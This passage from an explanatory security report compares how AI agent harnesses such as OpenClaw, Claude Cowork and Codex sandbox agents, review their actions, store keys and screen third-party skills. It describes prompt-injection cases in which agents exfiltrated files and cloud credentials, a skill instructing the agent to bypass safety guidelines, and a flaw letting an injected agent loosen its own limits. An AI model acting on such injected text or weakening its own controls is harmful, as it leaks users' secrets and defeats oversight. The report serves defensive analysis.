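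The first version of Cowork therefore ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. The user picks a folder to share, and only that folder and Claude's own settings folder on the real computer are visible from inside the virtual machine. The user can make a shared folder read-only, or let Claude read and write files but not delete them. The second option suits someone who wants help organizing old invoices without letting Claude delete any.

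Cowork's original design also ran the whole agent loop inside the virtual machine, and no component had the authority to let a command run outside it. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to sandbox it, so a careless click or a persuasive prompt injection can get a command run outside.

Anthropic later gave up some of this isolation. When the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all and couldn't help the user find out why. The engineers therefore moved the agent loop onto the user's computer but still ran code inside the virtual machine. They also moved out local MCP servers, add-on programs that connect an agent to other software through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic says that moving the loop had minimal impact on security because the virtual machine still confines the code that the agent runs. That seems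 right for code, but a local add-on now has the same access as ordinary software, and a connector to an online account reaches data that was never in the shared folder. The confinement of code is fixed, but the user or an administrator chooses which add-ons and connectors to allow.

Isolation also caused trouble for corporate security teams, because their software checks each employee's computer for suspicious activity but can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, though Anthropic admits this isn't the same as live monitoring. OpenClaw doesn't have this problem by default, since its commands run on the host like any other program's.

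### Codex and the 10,000 actions

OpenAI's Codex combines a sandbox with approvals from the start. In Default mode, the agent can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run commands locally without network access. It must ask before doing anything beyond that. In Full Access mode, the harness enforces none of these limits, leaving only the model's training to follow the rules. OpenAI says that, for its own staff, it aims to make everyday actions frictionless and stop riskier ones for review.

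Until April 2026, users had only these two choices, and many disliked the first. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI's staff avoided the interruptions. Some switched to Full Access. A "sizable minority" told Codex to allow every command beginning with "python", which, as with OpenClaw's lists, permits nearly anything. One settings file gave standing permission to a command that starts another copy of Codex with no restrictions. This is better evidence than the 93% figure that frequent prompts weaken security, because it shows people removing or weakening the control.

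Auto-review, the third mode, keeps the sandbox but has a separate agent decide whether the main agent may act outside it. The reviewer considers the request, what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely consequences, then approves or refuses. OpenAI separates reviewing requests from doing the task because training an agent to finish tasks pushes it to treat approval as another obstacle. When the reviewer refuses, it gives a reason so that the main agent can look for a safer method. The harness stops the run after repeated refusals.

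OpenAI illustrates the result with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from its internal use:

| What happened | Actions | Share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 | 92.80% |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 | 7.13% |
| Refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 | 0.04% |
| Refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 | 0.03% |

With manual approval, all 720 requests to leave the sandbox (7.2% of actions) would have interrupted someone. With auto-review, three requests did (0.03% of actions), a 240-fold reduction that OpenAI rounds to "roughly 200x". The company cautions that the ratios depend on the work and on how the sandbox is set up.

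The sandbox handles most actions, 9,280 of them, without involving the reviewer, which then approves 99% of the rest. OpenAI counts that approval rate as a sign of usability, whereas Anthropic read a 93% approval rate among people as a warning. Both readings can be right, but only because OpenAI also tested what its reviewer catches. On artificial test cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections aimed at running outside code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The prompt-injection figure drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and tampering are included, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional missed actions too minor to block.

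These rates allow a rough estimate of the reviewer's wrong approvals. If all seven refusals in the snapshot were correct, and the reviewer catches about 90% of the actions it should, then it should have refused nearly eight actions and it approved about one of them. At that rate of one in 10,000, a company whose agents take a million actions a day would have about a hundred wrong approvals a day. The estimate assumes that real requests resemble the test cases, and it would be lower if some of the refusals were false alarms. It also leaves out actions inside the sandbox, such as ruining a spreadsheet in the permitted folder, because the reviewer only checks requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI's user documentation lists this among the feature's limits.

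The reviewer in these tests was GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting. OpenAI found that stronger models were better at spotting risk and at recognising what the user wanted, so a newer one would probably do better on the same tests. The company still doesn't offer auto-review as a guarantee, and its own testers found cases where the reviewer approved commands it shouldn't have.

### The same controls with different defaults

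OpenClaw's auto mode is close to what Anthropic and OpenAI built, and its sandbox restricts network access more than many owners would like. But an OpenClaw owner starts without a sandbox or approval prompts and has to know that they exist to turn them on. A Codex user in Default mode starts with both, and a Cowork user starts with code confined to a virtual machine.

OpenClaw's defaults also apply when it runs a lab's harness. If the owner chooses auto mode and has Codex run the agent loop, OpenClaw normally selects Codex's sandbox and automatic reviewer, and overrides any looser settings in Codex. OpenClaw starts Claude Code in its ordinary permission mode, then applies OpenClaw's own command policy to Claude Code's permission requests. If that policy is "full", Claude Code can run without the prompts that Anthropic designed for it. Someone who picks Claude Code for its safeguards should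 check which of them still apply under OpenClaw.

### Where the limits failed

Three flaws in Claude Code let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust it. Developers often download other people's projects to look at them. Claude Code asks whether to trust a folder before working in it, but it processed some of the folder's contents before the user answered. In the most direct case, it read the project's settings at startup, and those settings could include commands that ran automatically, before the developer could answer "no." Anthropic received the reports between mid-2025 and January 2026. It fixed each flaw by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading or running the project's configuration.

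OpenClaw's developers had made a related mistake by treating every connection from the same machine as if it came from the owner. Both programs treated something as trusted because it was local. Anthropic's engineers now advise treating local connections, the opening of a project and the loading of its settings like requests from the internet.

Cowork's sandbox failed in a different way. Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's servers, so its network rules permitted that address. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the shared folder could get Claude to send other files through the permitted address to a stranger's Anthropic account. Anthropic's engineers write that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." Permitting an address also permitted everything that anyone could do there, but the engineers had thought of the permitted addresses as safe places.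 A checkpoint inside the virtual machine now passes only requests that carry that machine's session token.

The same caution applies to Codex users who turn on network access. The network rules start from a list of permitted addresses, but an asterisk in that list permits every public address that the user hasn't blocked. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends narrower rules.

Several of OpenClaw's failures were in the code that protects its settings. An agent with an owner-only tool can change some of the gateway's configuration, and a guard is supposed to block changes to sensitive settings. The guard missed several of these, including the sandbox policy and the gateway's login settings. A prompt injection could therefore have led an agent to loosen its own limits, and the change would have persisted. OSV's *OpenClaw* advisory rates this flaw 6.0 out of 10 (Medium), and version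 2026.4.20 fixed it. Rapid7 describes another flaw in earlier versions, in which the harness added some bundled tools after applying the owner's tool policy, so tools the owner had denied could become available again.

Version 2026.4.22 fixed four more flaws, known together as Claw Chain. Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, warned that the flaws could lead to data theft. An owner needs that version or later to have all of these fixes.

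The tool-policy flaw did the most harm to careful owners, who had written restrictions and had reason to think they worked. Owners who kept OpenClaw's defaults had denied no tools, so the flaw had little to undo. Anthropic's engineers report a similar pattern in their own products, where the standard isolation software held up but the parts they had written around it broke. These failures are a reason to build a boundary from old, heavily tested components and to keep its controls where the agent can't change them.

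### NanoClaw and NemoClaw

Some variants of OpenClaw's design start with that boundary in place. NanoClaw runs every agent in a container, so the agent can't open a folder that the owner hasn't shared. OpenClaw's own sandbox also uses containers, and an owner who turns it on for every session gets much of the same protection. The main difference is the default. NanoClaw restricts access until the owner adds it, while OpenClaw allows access until the owner removes it, so people who never open the settings are much less protected with OpenClaw.

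Running an agent in a container takes away some of the convenience that made OpenClaw popular. An owner can text an OpenClaw agent to find a lease "somewhere on my laptop", and it can search the whole disk, but an agent in a container can search only the folders that the owner has shared. Containers also isolate the agent less strongly than Cowork's virtual machine does, because they share the host operating system's kernel, and a serious flaw in the kernel could let code escape. A container also doesn't limit what the agent can do with the accounts that the owner connects.

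NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. When the owner installs it, NemoClaw isolates the agent using Linux kernel features, allows it to write only in two folders and applies a standard network policy. In April 2026, that policy allowed connections to NVIDIA's and Anthropic's model services, GitHub, OpenClaw's own sites, a software package registry and Telegram, according to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026). If the agent tries to reach any other address, NemoClaw intercepts the request and the owner decides whether to allow it.

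NemoClaw thus brings back the permission prompt, but the owner only has to decide whether the agent may contact a particular address, rather than interpret each command. These prompts should be less frequent and are easier to answer, though an unfamiliar address can still puzzle someone who isn't technical. The standard list of permitted addresses has the same weakness that Anthropic found in Cowork's. It includes GitHub and Telegram, which an agent could use to publish files or send messages as well as to look things up. An owner who doesn't use one of these services with the agent can tighten the boundary by removing it from the list.

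## Where keys and private data are kept, and how they leak

The dentist booking uses at least five secrets. The mail and calendar tokens are the most sensitive, because anyone who holds them can read the deployer's correspondence or move appointments without going through the agent. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* lists where each kind of secret is kept. Most are in one hidden folder in the owner's home directory. The exceptions are mainly environment variables, named values that a program receives when it starts.

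| Secret | What its holder can do | Where OpenClaw usually keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider key or sign-in | Run the model at the owner's expense | The agent's own database |
| Telegram bot token | Send and receive messages as the agent | The main settings file, a token file or an environment variable |
| Mail access token | Read and send the owner's mail | The gateway's shared database if the account connects through MCP, otherwise wherever the mail tool puts it |
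| Calendar access token | See and change appointments | The same as for mail |
| Gateway token | Instruct the agent with the owner's full powers | The main settings file, an environment variable or the secret store |

The agent's database also holds its transcripts, so a copy of that file would contain both the model credential and the dentist's email. Some private data is also stored outside the folder. Pogorelec notes that version 2.0 saves part of the transcript, unencrypted, in the owner's browser profile, which is partly why it starts faster.

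### From readable files to references

In January 2026, OpenClaw kept nearly all keys and private data in plain text. Meller's *It's incredible. It's terrifying. It's OpenClaw* (2026) pointed out that the files were also in predictable places. Infostealers, a common type of malware, search the usual folders for credentials and could take everything in seconds. Meller thought the agent's memory made such a theft worse than an ordinary password leak, because the thief would also get a description of the owner's work, colleagues and writing style, which is most of what they'd need to impersonate the owner. Meller works for 1Password, which sells a password manager, but OpenClaw's maintainers accept the point about the files.

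Their first remedy was to replace the key in the settings file with a reference, which can point to an environment variable, another file or an outside program such as a password manager. The gateway looks up the keys when it starts and holds them in memory. In OpenClaw's account of its security work, Steinberger says the aim is to keep credentials out of prompts, logs and transcripts. Prompts are the most important of these, because the harness sends them to the model provider.

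References help only if the owner also removes the plain-text keys. OpenClaw's *Secrets management*, from May 2026, makes references optional for each credential and warns that the agent can still read any plain-text key left in a file it can open, including backups and old copies of the settings. An audit command looks for keys left in plain text.

References also don't cover credentials that change automatically. Mail and calendar services often issue an access token that soon expires and a longer-lived refresh token that the program exchanges for new ones. OpenClaw has to keep rewriting these tokens, so it can't use a fixed reference to them. References may therefore not protect the two most sensitive secrets in the dentist example.

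OpenClaw also had at least one bug that could expose poorly protected credentials to someone with only limited access. GitLab lists its severity as 6.5 out of 10 (Medium), and version 2026.3.22 fixed it.

### The secret store in version 2.0

Version 2.0 added a fourth place that references can point to, a store inside OpenClaw. OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* describes two kinds of entry. After the owner saves a "protected" secret, OpenClaw's settings page and listing commands no longer show its value. OpenClaw passes an "agent-readable" entry in plain text to the commands the agent runs on the gateway's machine, and the agent can print it, send it or save it elsewhere.

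The store also helps owners avoid a very common mistake, which is pasting a key into the chat when the agent asks for one it lacks. The pasted key ends up in the transcript and in the next request to the model provider. In version 2.0, the agent can instead open a masked prompt where the owner types the key. The gateway writes it straight to the store, so the model never receives it.

But OpenClaw doesn't encrypt the store. Its September 2026 documentation warns that the values are "not encrypted at rest" and says that file permissions protect them. The Register criticised this when version 2.0 came out, according to the AI-generated summary in ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026). NVIDIA made the same choice in NemoClaw, its more locked-down version of OpenClaw. In June, NVIDIA's *Where does an AI coding agent store its API keys* (2026) described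 a plain-text file protected by permissions, without encryption or a keychain.

The file's permissions allow only the owner's account to open it. This keeps out other people with accounts on the same computer, but the agent normally runs under the owner's account and by default can run any command without asking. According to OpenClaw's *Secrets*, a reference doesn't stop an agent that runs commands on the host from reading files; the sandbox is meant to prevent that. The word "protected" is therefore accurate for OpenClaw's own screens and lists, but without a sandbox the agent may still be able to get the value.

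### What encryption would and wouldn't prevent

Encryption at rest means storing data in a scrambled form that requires a key to read. It would help if someone stole the computer, bought its old disk or found a backup. OpenClaw's maintainers recommend encrypting the whole disk, which protects a stolen machine that is switched off. It doesn't protect a file that someone copies while the machine is running, because the operating system decrypts the file as it reads it. Encrypting the store separately would protect such copies too, if the key was kept somewhere else.

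Encryption would protect much less against the agent. The gateway has to restart and work while its owner is asleep, so it can't wait for someone to type a password. It needs access to the decryption key, and other programs running under the same account can usually access whatever the gateway can. If a prompt injection leads an unsandboxed agent to look for keys, the agent could find the decryption key as well.

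Encryption would partly protect against infostealers. One that copies files in bulk and leaves would get only scrambled data, but one that keeps running under the owner's account could eventually read the keys the same way the gateway does. The missing encryption is therefore a real weakness, though an owner who can fix only one thing should turn on the sandbox first.

Auth0, which sells login systems, reached a similar view after ClawHavoc, a wave of malicious skills. It argues that even if an owner encrypts the file, changes the keys regularly and uses a secrets manager, a malicious skill will still have the same access as every other skill. Auth0 says the underlying problem is that OpenClaw cannot give a calendar skill only a calendar token.

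OpenClaw's maintainers suggest an outside vault for owners who want stronger storage. A vault takes the keys off the disk and lets the owner cancel them in one place, but the gateway needs a credential to open it. The setup for the password manager Bitwarden, for example, puts an access token in the gateway's environment. The owner then has one secret to guard instead of many, but that secret gives access to the others.

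### Giving the agent a placeholder

All of these methods eventually hand a real key to the agent or to a program it runs. The alternative is to give the agent a placeholder and have a separate service add the real key to each request. OpenClaw has an optional proxy that does this for commands. If the agent ran a script to check a calendar service, it would work like this:

1. The owner saves the calendar key as a protected secret and lists the exact addresses that may receive it.
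2. The gateway starts the script with an encrypted placeholder where the key would normally be.
3. The script sends its request through the proxy, which checks that the placeholder belongs to this command and that the destination is on the key's list.
4. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the key and forwards the request. If either check fails, it refuses.

If a prompt injection gets the agent to send the key to a stranger, the stranger receives only the placeholder, which does not work outside that gateway. The proxy's access also ends when the command finishes.

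The agent can still misuse the service. It could ask the calendar service to delete every appointment, and the proxy would supply the key. A permitted service might also repeat the details of a request in its reply, which would give the agent the real key. OpenClaw automatically uses placeholders for model provider keys that are stored as references. OpenClaw's *Secrets runtime model* warns that this isn't isolation, because the real key is still in the gateway's memory. The placeholders mainly keep the key out of logs and error messages.

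The proxy for commands is off by default and isn't available in OpenClaw's sandbox. Sandboxed commands don't get the placeholders either, so they can't use protected secrets from the store. Outside the sandbox, commands can use the placeholders, but the agent can also read the unencrypted database. The owner has to choose between restricting access to files and having a convenient way to use the keys, though the two would be most useful together.

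By default, the container in which Hermes Agent runs commands holds the owner's real API keys, so an agent manipulated by a prompt injection could read them and send them out. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes an option that puts placeholder tokens in the container and keeps the real keys with a proxy on the host. Someone who took over the container would get only tokens that work through that proxy and nowhere else. OpenClaw's comparison of itself with Hermes Agent calls both projects' proxies real protections but says that neither replaces isolating the process and its network.

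Limiting what a key can do also limits the damage if it is stolen. For one of its services, OpenAI tells developers to give the environment where an agent's code runs a separate key that can only connect that environment. A thief would gain far less from this key than from the developer's main key.

### Cowork's keychain and session token

Claude Cowork uses the same principle. The user's credentials stay in the host computer's keychain, the operating system's password store. The virtual machine gets a token with reduced permissions for that one session, and Anthropic can revoke it without cancelling the user's login. Anthropic's engineers reason that nothing inside the sandbox can leak a credential that never enters it, whether through a careless user, an attacker or a model that tries a clever way to finish its task.

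This is a clear advantage over OpenClaw's defaults. If a thief copies an ordinary API key from an OpenClaw folder, the owner has to notice, cancel the key and replace it everywhere they use it. Anthropic also has an easier job, since it runs the service the token gives access to and can issue any kind of token it likes. OpenClaw's maintainers have to work with the keys that dozens of other companies offer.

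### How credentials and files got past Anthropic's defences

An agent can leak secrets even if its own keys are stored in the right place. In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, a pasted prompt led Claude to send out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 repeats. The credentials were in a file that Amazon's cloud tools use, and Claude Code didn't need them for its own login, so a better secret store for the agent wouldn't have protected them. An OpenClaw owner who moves every OpenClaw key into a vault may have the same problem, because other programs leave keys on a developer's computer too.

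Anthropic's engineers say that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same, so the fix is to keep the credentials folder out of the agent's reach and block uploads to unknown addresses. After the exercise, staff shared the prompt in Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. They added a distinctive marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

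In the Cowork leak through a permitted address, the attacker obtained the user's files without stealing a key. The malicious file contained an API key for the attacker's own Anthropic account, and Claude used it to upload the user's other files. Anthropic later added a checkpoint that rejects keys supplied this way. The checkpoint has to be inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

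Projects often include a settings file with keys and addresses. OpenClaw ignores model provider keys and service addresses in these files, because a downloaded project could use them to route the owner's conversations through a stranger's model account.

When hidden instructions lead an agent to send data out, the leak is hard to find afterwards. According to Anthropic's engineers, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. An owner who checks the logs for break-ins may therefore find nothing wrong.

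### Moltbook and OpenCode: keys that someone else held

The best-known leak of agent credentials came from Moltbook, which was not an agent framework but a social network where AI agents could post and chat. Its name resembles Moltbot, which OpenClaw was briefly called that same week, but Moltbook was a separate website with its own founder and database. The founder said AI had written all of the site's code.

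On 31 January 2026, researchers at the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's whole database without logging in. Moltbook's hosted database service relies on customers to set rules for who may see which records, and those rules were missing. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents were exposed.

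Fortune (2026) accurately described the tokens as API keys for 1.5 million agents, but they only gave access to Moltbook accounts. A thief could have posted as any agent on the site, but couldn't have used its token to open the owner's mailbox or run up a bill with a model provider. The accounts belonged to only about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 each. It's less clear how Wiz counted the 35,000 email addresses. It found 29,631 on a waiting list for a new product, which leaves only about 5,400 from elsewhere, yet it also describes exposed personal information for more than 17,000 owners. Perhaps most of the owners' records had no email address.

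The private messages may have done more harm in proportion to their volume. Some contained working credentials for other services, including OpenAI API keys in plain text, which agents had shared assuming nobody else could read them. Write access to the records was also dangerous, because anyone who edited a popular post could have put a prompt injection in front of the thousands of agents that read Moltbook.

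Moltbook needed several attempts to fix the flaw. Wiz reported it at 22:06 UTC, and Moltbook secured the main tables by 23:29. The researchers then found that they could still edit posts, and later found more exposed tables. Moltbook finished the last fix at 01:00, just under three hours after the report. Wiz says it deleted the data it had accessed, but it can't vouch for anyone who accessed the data earlier. At least one other person had found the flaw: O'Reilly, who had also found the open OpenClaw gateways that month.

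An October 2026 leak at OpenCode did involve keys to model providers. Most people run OpenCode on their own computers, but the company also has an online console that can store users' API keys. According to slabb, in *OpenCode lost the keys that lived in its cloud*, attackers got into the console and took keys belonging to 1.4% of its users, some of whom were then billed more than $1,000. Anthropic and Google blocked the exposed keys, OpenAI refunded the stolen usage, and OpenCode promised to cover unauthorised charges. This is a developer's second-hand account, so the details are less certain than Wiz's.

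Keys that users had kept on their own disks were unaffected. Plain-text files on a home computer are weak storage, but an attacker has to break into each computer separately. A company that stores keys for thousands of customers can lose many of them at once. A deployer can limit the damage from either kind of theft by creating a separate key for each program, with a spending limit where the provider offers one.

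### What the model provider receives

The agent sends far more private data to the model provider than to anyone else, and as the dentist booking showed, it does so when everything is working properly. If the owner later switches the conversation to another company's model, the harness normally sends that company the whole history, including the emails.

OpenClaw redacts its logs and transcripts, and the owner can't turn this off. Redaction looks for known secrets and recognisable patterns, so it might catch an API key but will miss a diagnosis in a dentist's reminder. It also applies only to the local record, so it doesn't remove anything the provider has already received.

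Incognito mode also doesn't affect the provider's copy. Restarting the gateway erases the conversation, but until then the tools can still write files and contact outside services. Whoever operates the gateway can also watch the conversation live, so incognito mode can't be relied on to hide anything from an employer who runs the gateway.

Providers differ in how long they keep the messages and whether they may train on them, and the terms also depend on the type of account. A deployer should check both points before connecting a mailbox, because deleting a transcript in OpenClaw deletes only the local copy. A lab-built agent still discloses the messages to the provider, but the deployer has one fewer party to ask about the disclosure.

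The simplest way to reduce both the disclosure and the damage from a stolen token is to give the agent less to read. Meller describes a customer who first installed OpenClaw on a main laptop and was alarmed by how much it could reach. The customer moved it to a separate Mac mini and gave it its own email address and password manager account, as if it were a new employee. Anthropic's engineers haven't decided whether agents in general should have their own identities or borrow their users', and suspect the answer is a mixture. In the dentist example, a separate mailbox would work well. The owner would have to spend a few seconds forwarding the reminder, but a search of that mailbox would find very little else.

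## Skills and plug-ins written by strangers

The deployer in the dentist example might install a skill to teach the agent how to handle mail. A skill needs only one text file, according to OpenClaw's November 2026 documentation page, *Skills*. Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, in *ClawHub Security Signals*, examined 67,453 skills on the ClawHub marketplace at the end of May 2026. About 20% came with other files, and 10% included code.

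An agent normally starts by reading only the descriptions of its skills. When a description seems to fit the task, the agent loads the rest of that skill into its context, which then contains the stranger's instructions alongside the deployer's.

A plug-in is a package of code that adds a function to OpenClaw itself, such as a chat channel or control of a web browser. It can also include skills.

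### Installation and permissions

The owner can install a skill from ClawHub with one command, or install one from skills.sh (another public marketplace), a code repository or a local folder. By default, the skill goes into one agent's workspace, but the owner can choose to share it with every agent on the machine. An organisation can have OpenClaw run the organisation's own checking program before each installation. OpenClaw cancels the installation if that program doesn't return a valid decision.

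A skill inherits the agent's permissions instead of having its own. According to the security company Snyk (2026), this lets it run commands, read and write files, use credentials in environment variables and settings files, send messages, and change the agent's memory. The sandbox is off by default, so a skill can do nearly everything the owner's account can.

The owner can list which skills each agent may use, but OpenClaw warns that this list doesn't restrict shell commands. An agent allowed only a weather skill can still run any command its tool policy permits. If a skill needs an API key, OpenClaw supplies the key to the host process for that turn and keeps it out of the sandbox. This limits how long the key is available but not which skill can use it, the same problem Auth0 raised about calendar tokens.

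### Code that runs and text that steers

Anthropic's engineers write that any outside resource an agent uses carries two risks. Its code can do harm when it runs, and its text can act as a prompt injection. The usual checks on other people's software (pinning the version, verifying the signature and reading the source) address only the first risk.

OpenClaw gives two examples of skills that virus scanners weren't built to catch. One summarises logs but includes a script that sends them elsewhere. The other isn't malicious, but it directs the agent to a command-line tool that wipes a company's live system if one option is wrong. Attackers usually combine malicious code with prompt injection, text that encourages the model to run code it might otherwise refuse. Snyk found malicious code in every skill it confirmed as malicious and prompt injection in 91% of them.

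Chang, Narajala and Habler, who work at Cisco, tested a single skill called "What Would Elon Do?" Their scanner found nine problems, two of them critical. One was a command that silently sent data to the skill author's server. The other was an instruction to bypass the assistant's safety guidelines and run that command without asking. OpenClaw ran the skill, and the researchers concluded that OpenClaw "fails decisively". The test shows that OpenClaw would carry out a harmful skill's instructions, but not how common such skills are.

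The skill appears to have been a demonstration by Jamieson O'Reilly, who had also found the open gateways in January. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, it only showed users a message saying that someone had harmlessly hacked them. O'Reilly had written a script to add 4,000 false downloads. The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot* reports that this put the skill at the top of the download chart, and that developers in seven countries downloaded it before O'Reilly ended the experiment.

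Claude Code asked the user before running the same skill's command, according to Prompt Risk DB's *Supply Chain Compromise via Poisoned ClawdBot Skill*. The user approved it because O'Reilly had registered a web address that looked like the marketplace's. The user could have refused at the permission prompt, but had no good way to tell that they should.

### How many skills are malicious

Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) describes an audit of every skill then on ClawHub. An OpenClaw agent carried out the audit with Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security firm, who validated each finding. They found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which seemed to come from one campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc. These skills typically told the user to install a "prerequisite" that was password-stealing malware. Seventeen posed as tools for Gmail, Google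 Calendar and similar services.

An academic audit, *ClawdPwned*, found a much smaller share. The published results are easier to compare side by side:

| Source and date (2026) | Skills examined | What the source counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | 2,857 | Malicious | 341 (11.9%) |
| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 | Malicious | 824 (about 7.7%) |
| Snyk, 5 February | 3,984 | At least one security flaw | 1,467 (36.8%) |
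| Snyk, 5 February | 3,984 | At least one critical flaw | 534 (13.4%) |
| Snyk, 5 February | 3,984 | Confirmed malicious | 76 (1.9%) |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | Likely malicious | 49 (1.9%) |
| Koc and colleagues, 31 May | 67,453 | "Malicious" verdict from ClawHub | 206 (0.3%) |

Koi's count of malicious skills more than doubled in two weeks, but the marketplace nearly quadrupled in size, so the malicious share fell. The later count of 824 also looks like a running total, so it may include skills that ClawHub had already removed.

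Snyk's 36.8% is the share of skills with any flaw, and most of these skills have not been shown to be malicious. They include skills that fetch web pages or other outside content (17.7% of ClawHub), which is often their whole purpose, and skills whose authors accidentally left a key in the text. The report's headline, "Prompt Injection in 36%" and "1467 Malicious Payloads", is therefore wrong. The 1,467 figure is the number of skills with any flaw, and the prompt injection detector flagged only 2.6% of ClawHub's skills.

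Flawed skills can do damage even without malicious intent. Snyk's *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026) reports that 283 of the same 3,984 skills could expose credentials through insecure design. The author of such a skill can fix it, but the marketplace should delete a malicious skill and ban its publisher.

The gap between the audit that found 12% of skills malicious and the two that found about 2% is harder to explain. ClawHavoc added hundreds of near-identical skills, so the result depends heavily on which day the researchers collected their sample. Snyk's staff also reviewed only hundreds of skills by hand, so its count of 76 is a minimum. I would not use any of these percentages as an estimate for the marketplace today.

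The 0.3% from Koc and colleagues is the newest marketplace-wide figure, but it dates from after ClawHub began removing malicious skills and banning their publishers. An AI model, almost always GPT-5.5, assigned the labels, and Koc and colleagues warn against using them to measure how common malicious skills are. One skill labelled "malicious" was a browser tool that openly offered to get around websites' bot detection, which wouldn't necessarily harm the person who installed it. Another 25,504 skills (37.8%) were labelled "suspicious", meaning users should review them before trusting them.

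### ClawHub's screening

In early February, according to Snyk, publishing a skill on ClawHub required one text file and a GitHub account at least a week old, but no security review. After the first malware appeared, ClawHub began sending skills to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines. It then added ClawScan, an AI reviewer that looks for risks specific to agents.

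Since June, ClawScan has weighed the results of three scanners before a new version goes on the marketplace. VirusTotal checks for known malware, a second scanner checks for dangerous patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector compares a skill's stated purpose with its instructions and abilities. OpenClaw also attaches a "Skill Card" to every skill, which lists its publisher, abilities and scan results. Cryptographic signing, which would let users verify the publisher, was still a proposal in May.

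The scanners rarely flag the same skills. No pair agreed on more than 10.4% of the skills that either had flagged, and all three agreed on just 468. Koc and colleagues attribute this to the scanners' different purposes, citing the malicious group of 206 skills, of which VirusTotal flagged 73% and SkillSpector only 7%. But SkillSpector had no result for 192 of those skills and flagged all 14 of the others, so its 7% reflects missing results more than an inability to recognise malicious skills.

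Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, found five harmful skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked between February and May. Two delivered password stealers using the same false-prerequisite trick as ClawHavoc, and one of these had a "Pass" from ClawHub's audit until mid-May. A third had a file too large for many scanners to process. The other two made money from the agent's behaviour. One steered financial advice towards links that paid its publisher, and the other had agents pool cryptocurrency for a scheme that favoured its operator. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. The screening didn't yet include SkillSpector, so these cases don't show how well the current version works.

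Signed-in users can report a listing, and moderators can hide it or ban its publisher. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, reports of a vulnerability in an honest skill have to go to its author because ClawHub "does not maintain or patch" other people's code. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* adds that even a "Pass" is no guarantee.

### What strict screening costs

According to OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation*, authors can request a new scan or appeal if they think ClawHub has wrongly flagged their work. In about a month to the end of April, the team closed more than 700 moderation issues. OpenClaw says about 460 of them, roughly two-thirds, were appeals from authors whose skills had been automatically flagged as "suspicious" by mistake. These figures don't give the flag's error rate, because that would require the total number of flags, and people who publish malware have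 less reason to appeal. But each of these appeals took up an honest author's time and a moderator's, while malicious skills were still getting through.

False alarms are hard to avoid when malicious skills are so rare. In the May data, VirusTotal flagged 5,225 skills, but ClawHub's final verdict classified only 150 of them, under 3%, as malicious. Blocking every skill that any scanner flagged would have removed 35,600 skills, more than half the marketplace.

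ClawHub therefore shows many findings as warnings and leaves the decision to the user. In April, its *What Would Elon Do?* listing was labelled "suspicious" but still had a download button. More than a third of skills are labelled suspicious, so users may come to ignore the warning, much as they do with permission prompts. An honest author's skill can also deserve the label. One skill labelled suspicious, a controller for Roku streaming devices, came from a known OpenClaw maintainer. The skill was genuine, but its description didn't make plain that it could also take commands through Telegram without clear access control.

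OpenClaw advises owners to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and read them before turning them on. This is fairly practical, because the median main file of a "clean" skill is about 4,000 characters long and takes a few minutes to read. For the one in ten that include code, the owner also needs to be able to read the code.

### Changes after approval

Reading a skill protects the owner only until the skill changes. Anthropic's engineers point out that someone who installs a tool locally can inspect it and pin its version. A remote tool, such as an online calendar connector, runs on its operator's computers, so the operator can replace the code at any time and the user's earlier approval will still apply.

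A local skill changes only when someone changes its files, usually by installing an update. OpenClaw's managed skill library gives every saved version an identifier calculated from all its files, so editing even a helper script creates a new version. A session keeps the version it started with until someone attaches a newer one.

A local skill has the same weakness as a remote tool if it makes the agent fetch instructions from the internet. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a security firm got a harmless-looking skill into popular marketplaces. The skill passed every check, and in June the firm changed the material behind one of the skill's links. Snyk found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills, and 21% of the malicious ones, depended on outside content that could control the agent's behaviour.

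Updates are a risk too. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August that attackers had cloned skills and later added code to steal credentials. The researchers, at Zenity Labs, attributed 1.7 million downloads to one family of skills, though O'Reilly's experiment gives reason for caution about download totals. OpenClaw can update all of an agent's ClawHub skills with one command, which quickly delivers security fixes along with any malicious changes a publisher has made.

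### The labs' directories

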